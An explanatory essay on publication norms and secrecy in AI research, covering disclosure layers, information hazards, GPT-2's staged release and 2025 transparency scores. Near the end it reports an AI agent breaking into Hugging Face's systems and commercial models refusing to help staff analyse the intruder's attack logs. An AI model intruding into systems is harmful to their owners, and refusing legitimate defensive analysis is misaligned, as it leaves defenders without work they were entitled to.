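# Publication norms and secrecy in AI research

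## What parts of an AI result can be kept secret?

Publication norms are researchers' customs for deciding what to make public, when, and to whom. In AI, these norms have long favoured openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed to a backlash among researchers against a closed-access journal, and to leading conferences that had begun to demand code and data along with papers. Openness has since come under pressure because some researchers worry that published methods will help people do harm, and because frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, have a great deal of money at stake in methods their competitors lack.

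The main ideas behind today's language models are already public, so any move towards secrecy starts late. Whether anything worth hiding remains depends on how much work it still takes to build a model from those ideas.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that start out random and change during training. The main phase of training, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of text. A program repeatedly runs the model on some of this text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

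The whole procedure fits on a few pages. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, posted on 12 February 2026, is a 200-line Python file that trains a tiny model, with 4,192 weights, on 32,000 first names. *Lessons From Microgpt* (mukhal, 2026) admiringly quotes a comment at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." Training takes about a minute on a laptop, after which the program prints invented names such as "kamon" and "karai". The program measures progress by the loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Blind guessing among the 27 symbols gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, roughly the same as guessing among 11 equally likely symbols.

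A pretrained model only continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers first keep training it in the same way on curated conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave much the same outline in a November 2026 post: build a large computer, pretrain a model on a large body of data, then use finetuning, reinforcement learning and other techniques to draw out what the model can do.

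### Five layers of a result

In his comment, Karpathy counts everything that separates 200 lines of Python from a frontier model as efficiency. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, treated publication as a matter of degree, ranging from basic results and insights through detailed results, code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. For studying secrecy, it helps to divide this range slightly differently, into existence proof, principle, recipe, tacit knowledge and artefacts, so that it includes what nobody writes down. The pretraining of a large transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can illustrate all five.

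With an existence proof, the public knows that someone has achieved a result but not how. Pachocki's post, for example, gives the log-perplexity (the same next-token loss that microgpt prints) of successive OpenAI models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce solutions to open problems in mathematics. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI made these improvements. Frontier developers usually keep even such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

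Such figures mainly give a competitor a reason to keep spending, because they show that the loss can go at least that low and that new abilities appeared when it did. They are hard to use for much else, because developers test on different data and the measure covers only pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely changed on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which nearly all of the company's progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

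The principle is the general idea behind a method, short enough to state in a few sentences. Here it is that larger models trained on more text predict better, and do so regularly enough for developers to forecast the gain. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, restate a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which in simplified notation is

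$$L = F + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $F$ the error that remains however large both become. Anyone can read this.

Other principles may not be public or may not have been discovered yet. Pachocki wrote that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years. He thought an "avalanche" of pretraining advances was conceivable as early as 2027, with AI systems making many of the discoveries. A developer that found such an insight and did not disclose it would have an algorithmic secret, an unpublished method that gets better results from the same computing power. Algorithmic secrets could range in length from three sentences to an entire code base, and I doubt they are all equally hard to guard.

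The recipe is the written detail needed to carry out a method: settings, data mixture, code and order of steps. In microgpt's recipe, the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, starts at 0.01 and falls linearly to zero, and each step uses a single name. For large models, every such choice becomes a research problem. By Karpathy's account, developers filter and deduplicate their text and mix web pages, books and code in careful proportions. They process millions of tokens per step (the batch size), and they raise the learning rate gradually before lowering it on a schedule. The scaling formula doesn't give the right values for these settings, which depend on the model size, batch size and data, so a setting that worked for one model may fail for another. A mistake can waste millions of dollars of computing, so teams run many small experiments before they commit to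 a large one.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from colleagues and have not written down, or cannot easily write down. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge-sharing at work, traces the idea to Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and its examples include awareness of past failures and rules of thumb. If the loss jumps halfway through an expensive pretraining run, an experienced engineer has a view on whether it will settle by itself or whether to go back to the last saved copy, and on what to try next if neither works. A few teams have published logbooks that record such decisions, and sociologists have studied tacit knowledge among weapons designers and laser builders.

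The engineering detail of a result consists of the recipe and tacit knowledge, and the border between them moves as know-how is written down. According to *Hivemind*, staff leave much of what they know unwritten because they are busy or don't know who would want it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can recover some tacit knowledge from the decisions experts make. Written know-how is easier to teach and easier to steal.

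Developers can also keep the artefacts secret: code, training data and model weights. Code is both an artefact that people can run and a recipe that they can read. Anyone with the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the finished model without knowing how it was trained, but that doesn't necessarily mean they can build a better one.

Public code can be enough for an outsider to train a small chat model, but not a frontier one. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a project by Andrej Karpathy, about 8,000 lines of code that cover the steps from training a model to chatting with it. Four hours of training on a rented machine costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation. Extending the training to twelve hours brings the total to just under $300 and produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, whose full weights OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse.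 Karpathy says a frontier model takes thousands of processors running for months.

Insights, code and model weights help different groups when disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that a strong insight most helps capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups more, since a strong group could rebuild it from the paper, and weights most help people who cannot afford the training run. Partial disclosure was already common when concern about misuse arose. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that researchers often left out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons.

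### Why developers withhold results

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the safety worry its standard name in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His subtypes roughly match the layers above. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and Bostrom added that merely showing something is possible can prompt others to attempt it. He also counted implicit information, such as a firm's processes, which a competitor might imitate. He thought secrecy could also be hazardous, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable and work harder on it.

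Research is dual-use when the same result can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Biologists have argued over the term for decades, usually about particular organisms or experiments. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that AI research is harder to classify because so much of it develops general capabilities. A better learning-rate schedule, for example, improves the whole model, including any capabilities a criminal could use, even though the schedule has no harmful application of its own.

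Besides preventing misuse, a developer may want secrecy to slow its rivals or the field as a whole. Bostrom made a military version of this argument. If a country cannot keep its weapons secret for more than about one generation beyond its enemy's level, faster research may not lengthen its lead and may only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons. The leader might then do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Applied to AI, the argument would justify withholding a training method that is harmless in itself, because publishing it would let everyone move faster. The remaining motive is commercial advantage, which can apply even when nobody thinks the result is dangerous.

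People often mix these motives, partly because withholding a result can serve all of them at once. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that laboratories could use misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, so they wanted established institutions to govern such decisions. Success also differs by motive. A six-month delay may be worth a lot of money to a company, but its value against misuse depends largely on whether anyone uses the time to build defences. Sometimes the motives conflict. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures against the company's competitive interest because he wanted developers to agree on shared safety measures and on limits tied partly to those figures.

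### Two claims about secrecy

A common claim is that controls fail once the principles are public. Its core reasoning comes from Bostrom, who wrote that a general idea "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires", since such a developer can work out the details. Sceptics add that another group will build and release the technology anyway if the motivation is strong enough. Because Bostrom's reasoning assumes a "suitably prepared" developer, the claim could hold for a rival laboratory with its own large computers and experienced staff but fail for a lone criminal.

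The opposing claim is that engineering detail is the real bottleneck and that developers can therefore protect it. These two points need separate evidence, because engineering detail might be slow and expensive to work out but still leak easily, in a file or through an employee who changes jobs.

Both claims assume that a would-be rival lacks knowledge, but it may lack computers instead. Mertens and colleagues examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to split scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad question-and-answer benchmark, into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder for each model. The developer effect is their "secret sauce", meaning anything that lets one company get more than another from the same compute, whether better data or better engineering. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds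 of the score by 0.79. At equal compute, Microsoft's models stood 1.41 above those of small developers, an advantage equivalent to having $10^{1.41/0.79}$, or about 60, times as much compute.

At the frontier, though, scale far outweighed such differences. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest part of the data, and GPT-4.5, the best in the latest part. By the study's estimate, compute explained 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's.

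This is evidence against the view that secrets alone keep the leaders ahead, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The estimated developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have standard errors nearly as large as the effects themselves. The compute figures for large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders, although scale remained dominant when Mertens and colleagues excluded those models. They also left out reasoning models, which depend heavily on later training. Their data include only models that were finished and released. If completing a training run as large as GPT-4.5's takes rare engineering skill, the effect of that skill appears in the regression as an effect of compute.

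## How have AI developers restricted publication so far?

When OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to share papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research, wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that as OpenAI got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build AI first. For the time being he favoured sharing everything, because it attracted recruits. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI made the exchange public in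 March 2024 in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

Sutskever's "science" would have covered principles as well as engineering detail. OpenAI's public position was vaguer. In its Charter of April 2018, a short statement of its operating principles, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. It didn't say which results it would withhold or who would decide.

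The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of keeping advanced AI safe, went much further in November 2018. Its director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. This reversed the usual practice of publishing results unless someone argued for withholding them. Soares worried that insights into how intelligent systems reason would also help people build them. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether every idea was safe to publish.

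MIRI's policy covered every layer of its research, including principles. The institute followed it for its newer research programme but still published some of its older line of theory. In December 2020 it reported that the newer programme had made too little progress and that it was winding the work down. Outsiders had almost no information with which to judge whether the results were dangerous or useful.

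### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI acted on the Charter's warning on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages. With the announcement, OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it, but it held back the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

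OpenAI did disclose the basic idea behind GPT-2. The model was a direct scale-up of the company's earlier GPT, with more than ten times the weights and more than ten times the data, and it was trained only to predict the next word. In a footnote, OpenAI also explained how it got reasonably good text without checking it by hand. It collected the pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval.

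OpenAI said it withheld the model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the result, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It also conceded that the underlying techniques were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field down.

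In May OpenAI replaced its earlier refusal with a schedule it called staged release. It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest, with time between releases to observe the effects, and share the larger models early with selected partners.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it or reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Technical paper and code for generating text |
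| May | 355 million weights | About 250,000 sample texts per model and setting, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million weights | A model legal agreement for sharing with partners, and news that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion weights | Code, a detector for the model's text, and the finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Synced (2019) dated the last release to 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. (OpenAI at first gave slightly different sizes for the smaller models, so older accounts speak of 117, 345 and 762 million.)

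Before releasing the May model, OpenAI considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged that many groups could already train a model of the May size, which made withholding it less useful.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI's staff monitored public online forums for signs of misuse. By November, they had found people discussing misuse, including spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Most of the people discussing it had little technical understanding. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

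OpenAI's partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles that the model had generated and a person had selected. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A later Cornell survey gave credibility scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a deployed system would need to catch at least 99.9%. A detector that wrongly flagged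 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

These tests showed that GPT-2 could be useful to propagandists, but the monitoring found none using it. The monitoring is the weaker evidence because few people had the full model for most of those months, and anyone running a competent disinformation campaign would have had good reason not to discuss it on a public forum.

### Replications and critics

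Other laboratories copied the approach. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" and listed laboratories that followed its example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, limited the release of a chatbot and described how people could abuse it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the large version of GROVER, a model similar to OpenAI's, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator, on the grounds that equivalent models were already public.

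Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained his own 1.5-billion-weight version by June 2019 and planned to put it online. He decided not to after discussing it with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Crootof recounts that he wanted to help establish norms of responsible release. Leahy worried that if any capable hobbyist could override a laboratory's decision within months, laboratories would have no reason to pause at all. He did not claim that his copy would do much harm, and he later reported that it performed well below OpenAI's model, so his decision may have withheld little.

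On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its third model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of the 1.5-billion-weight model that OpenAI was withholding. They adapted GROVER's public code and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description of the Reddit method, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reported that their model roughly matched the original on standard tests. They argued that withholding the model protected nobody because others could also replicate it, and that researchers needed large models to study how to detect machine-written text.

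The first public copy of GPT-2 appeared about six months after OpenAI announced the model and about ten weeks before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, although larger models had also come out by then, because it wanted to give the field a complete test case. The case is a limited test of secrecy because OpenAI had published the principle and enough of the method for two people without a laboratory to work out the rest.

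Critics objected to OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 well before any copy of the model appeared. Some accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Dynamically Typed's *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?* summarised a more substantial case for release, made by Hugh Zhang. He argued that society has coped fairly well with image editing because everyone knows that anybody can alter a photograph. It did worse in Stalin's day, when only the powerful could doctor pictures and most people believed what they saw. In his view, keeping GPT-2 secret would leave it to states and organisations able to rebuild it, and the public would stay naive.

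*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in The Gradient, defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's historical comparison depends on how quickly the public learns, and the staged release helped a little with that. In spring 2019 a programmer named Adam King set up a website where anyone could type a prompt and watch the smaller models continue it, so people could find out what such systems did without having the largest one.

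Commentators also disagreed about what kind of threat OpenAI had identified. The fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) compared it to a zero-day, a computer security flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has had time to fix it. The post argued for release because the case for it had received little careful attention, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI had chosen correctly.

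Crootof shared Whittlestone and Ovadya's suspicion that laboratories would use safety as a pretext. She thought a laboratory could partly make up for withholding results by explaining what its system can do and why it is withholding them. Others could then judge whether the danger is plausible and criticise weak excuses. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2. It had also shared the larger models with outside researchers, which reduced the advantage that closed publication gives big institutions. This approach is harder to use when the reason for withholding a result is itself too sensitive to explain.

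### Attempts at shared rules

OpenAI's experiment followed a year of discussion about how researchers should collectively handle such results. In February 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might exploit the technology. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues write in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that two of the report's four main recommendations concerned dual-use research. One was that researchers should take possible misuse seriously and adopt norms to deal with it, and the other was that they should learn from fields with more experience of the problem. The report also suggested that researchers explore assessing risks before publication and sharing some results only with selected groups. The recommendations were not binding, but three of the report's authors, Brundage,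 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, also signed the GPT-2 announcement, so OpenAI's experiment put some of their own suggestions into practice.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had more power because researchers need it to publish. For its 2020 meeting, it required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. Authors generally complied, though those with theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asks, among many other things, whether the authors have discussed possible negative effects. The requirement made researchers write about harm but did not change who decided whether to publish. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, was concerned that researchers writing such statements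 rarely have training in assessing risk, and that a published list of harms might give someone ideas for misuse.

The Partnership on AI had been working on publication norms with OpenAI since 2019, and in 2021 it published six recommendations. It asked individual researchers to disclose more about their work in papers and to make it normal to discuss the work's possible consequences. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and to praise staff who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider such discussion in peer review and to set up a separate review for risky papers. NeurIPS already did something like both. The recommendations were voluntary, and the Partnership did not ask anyone to keep a particular result secret.

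The Partnership on AI's accompanying material gave more practical help, listing ways to delay or limit publication. Researchers could fix a release date in advance, wait for a particular event such as a rival coming close to the same result, or set a date to reconsider. They could also publish an insight without the trained model, or the model without the method. The material explained why AI researchers could not simply copy computer security, where someone who finds a flaw normally warns the software's maker before telling the public. If a new method can make convincing fake video, nobody can issue a fix, because the weakness lies in human vision.

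The Partnership also worried that if one laboratory delayed a release to work on safeguards, a competitor might launch a similar system without any. A researcher who kept quiet about a risky discovery might lose the credit for it. To protect that credit, Wasil and colleagues proposed private repositories that record when a researcher deposited a finding. They also proposed review boards for catastrophic risk and a questionnaire that staff would complete before publishing.

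Researchers who work on AI safety worried more narrowly that their own results might speed up the development of dangerous systems. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician in the field, called for a shared information-hazard policy covering which results to publish, whom to ask when unsure, and what to do with results they kept private. She said that organisations probably had internal rules but did not discuss or coordinate them. The policy would be voluntary, though colleagues might share more unpublished work with those who pledged to follow it. Others replied that no fixed rule could anticipate a new insight, and that the wider AI research community should have a say. Kosoy disagreed with the second point because that community was the group she wanted to keep results from.

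Nobody produced the common policy, but some organisations wrote their own. Conjecture, a London company that Leahy co-founded in 2022, published one that July. It sorted information into three classes: secret (for named individuals), private (for a defined group) and public. The company wanted to avoid speeding up AI capabilities and hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules. Outsiders can't really tell whether Conjecture's staff followed the policy, because they wouldn't see information that was successfully withheld. The policy was a change of direction for Leahy, who in the intervening years had helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and released open language models in the style of GPT-3.

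### Secrecy becomes the default

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 still described much of how the model was made, including the number of weights (175 billion for the largest model), the proportions of the data mixture, the batch sizes and the learning rates. But OpenAI had stopped releasing the weights themselves and instead sold access to the model over the internet.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld most details of how it built the model. Its 98-page technical report consists mostly of test scores and a long account of risks and safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer, that it pretrained the model on public and licensed data to predict the next token, and that it used human feedback in later training. It left out the model's size, further details of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training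 method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4, though he expected safety to become more important. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he replied: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He had written something similar in a private email seven years earlier, in 2016, but had not mentioned protecting a product. With GPT-2, OpenAI had named particular abuses, looked for them and published what it found. It tested GPT-4 extensively for misuse, but never explained which abuse would become easier if readers knew, for example, the batch size.

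Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave a different justification. In March 2023 it said that it generally did not publish its work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress in AI, as Wasil and colleagues also note. The policy allows safety research to be published, and Anthropic has published a great deal of it. But the boundary between safety and capabilities research is blurry. In December 2022 Anthropic described how a model can criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, which makes the model less harmful but also reduces the human labour needed to train a useful assistant. The policy also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decides a given case.

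Google kept publishing openly for longer, partly because its researchers had built their careers on publishing. Its staff wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and its London laboratory, DeepMind, published the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Wasil and colleagues thought the 2022 paper might have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, told *Time* around the start of 2023 that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end. In February 2023, according to the *Washington Post*, Google's research chief Jeff Dean told staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

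In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under the new rules. According to the interviews, the company was also reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Google replied that it remained committed to publishing research. The rules are not public, but if the account is accurate, the embargo covers general principles as well as detailed methods, and its purpose is mainly commercial.

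### What companies disclosed by the end of 2025

The fullest measure of what companies disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model, on topics from the size of the training data to the handling of complaints. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers used public documents to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

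The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model that year.

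The index's 34 "upstream" questions bear most on secrecy. They cover data, compute, methods and cost, which is roughly the information about how a model is made. On average, companies answered 27% of these questions, compared with nearly half of those about the finished model and its use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each answered three or fewer of the 34.

| Share of questions answered | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | IBM | Average of all 13 |
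|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 100% | 31% |
| Properties of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 15% |
| Compute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 44% | 100% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 37% |

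Anthropic and OpenAI disclose almost nothing about data and compute but a good deal about risks and safeguards, much as OpenAI predicted in its Charter. Meta and DeepSeek release their models' weights, which makes basic facts about the models hard to hide, but they disclose far less about risk. Of the five companies in the index that released weights, only IBM also released code that outsiders could use to train and run the model.

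IBM disclosed that it spent about $10 million building a model with 8 billion weights, including $2 million on the final pretraining run. A company can therefore publish such details without apparent harm to itself. But IBM sells small models to businesses, and it may have less to lose than a company whose main asset is a lead over its competitors. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

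The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the change. The researchers rewrote the index for 2025 and left only 9 of the 100 questions the same. They tightened several others because companies had been earning points for empty answers, such as stating that a language model can generate text. Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was still among the highest. Fewer companies disclosed the stages and objectives of their training than in earlier editions. Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

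Wan and colleagues suggest that developers have a legal motive for hiding their training data, separate from concerns about misuse or rival engineers. Authors and publishers are suing several developers for training on their work, and a list of sources would help them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. With compute, the motive may be competitive, since companies invest so heavily in it that they may regard the details as an asset. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason for leaving some questions unanswered, but both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for that question.

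### Practice in 2026

The pattern persisted into 2026. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate annual survey of the field, found that the most advanced models were the least transparent and that developers disclosed little about how they trained them, according to an April article by A News citing Axios.

Anthropic also withheld a model from the public because of what people might do with it. According to the same report, its Claude Mythos Preview could find serious security flaws in software, and the company gave access only to a small group of organisations so that defenders could prepare. OpenAI's reasoning was similar when it shared the larger GPT-2 models with partners in 2019, but it also published a paper and enough detail for two graduates to rebuild the model in six months. As with OpenAI's published loss figures, anyone hoping to rebuild Mythos Preview knows that the result is possible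 but has to work out how to achieve it.

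## When does withholding a result reduce harm?

Restricting access to Mythos Preview helps only if attackers can't soon get a similar tool elsewhere and defenders use the delay to prepare. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe included similar conditions in a framework for any research result that could help both attackers and defenders. They asked whether publishing the result would, on balance, make misuse more or less harmful.

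The framework covers deliberate misuse but leaves out most of the reasons people publish research, such as economic growth and scientific progress. A result could therefore increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

### Attackers and defenders

The framework starts with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. If either is likely, withholding it achieves little. Researchers often also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore this argument, because every laboratory could use it and then nobody would withhold anything. They suggested asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good question for someone designing a norm, but if other laboratories don't follow the norm, one laboratory's restraint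 keeps a result secret only until another laboratory publishes it.

How much harm withholding a result prevents also depends on whether attackers could use it. They have to find the paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment. Defensive research can help attackers too, since a forger can practise evading a published detector.

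Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, the zone includes nearly every competent group in the world. If the publication includes ready-made attack code, the zone extends to people with almost no skill.

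Defenders also need to be able to use the knowledge, and publication helps them less if they would have had it anyway. A paper might give them an idea for a safeguard or just alert them to a threat. The alert helps little if there is only one way to misuse the technology and everyone already knows it.

Finally, publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and people can adopt it at a reasonable cost. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the update to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are harder still to defend against, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves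 from one.

### Does the rule from computer security carry over?

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from the computer-security custom of "responsible disclosure", in which researchers warn a software maker of a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, saying such models were not dangerous. He later defended the immediate release of his own team's model by arguing that researchers needed access to such models because they were dangerous.

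Shevlane and Dafoe thought the custom transferred poorly for a reason similar to the Partnership on AI's. They argued that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which can be as hard to patch as human vision. They described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, which is normally useful. A detector might have caught it, but somebody would have had to monitor the calls and put up with false alarms about real executives.

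Forgers can also adapt to detectors. When the GROVER team filtered out the fake articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. And the likely defenders are often large technology companies, whose AI researchers might have found the result themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

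Their main examples, fake text and fake voices, suit the argument well. AI systems that find software flaws are a harder test, because programmers can patch what these systems find. The security custom works for each flaw but less well for a paper explaining how to build the system, since a patch fixes one flaw and attackers can use the method to look for more. Security researchers have long treated attack tools as a separate problem. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) traces the tension over such tools to the 1990s and points to an imbalance of resources between attackers and defenders.

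Researchers who develop AI attack tools don't reliably publish defences against them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Of these, 57% acknowledged that the work could be misused, but only 15% reported countermeasures, or 33% if general defensive advice counts. The review also found that 43% released no code, though without giving security as the reason.

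Even an existing repair takes time to reach people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a patch protects nobody until someone has checked it and users have installed it. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that reports flaws found with AI to the organisations that need to fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly those organisations fix them.

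Some evidence also supports openness. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions with commercial AI models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff did the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, a model whose weights are public. The refusals show that restrictions can hinder defenders as well as attackers. But these were restrictions on using a model, so the case is weak evidence about publishing research.

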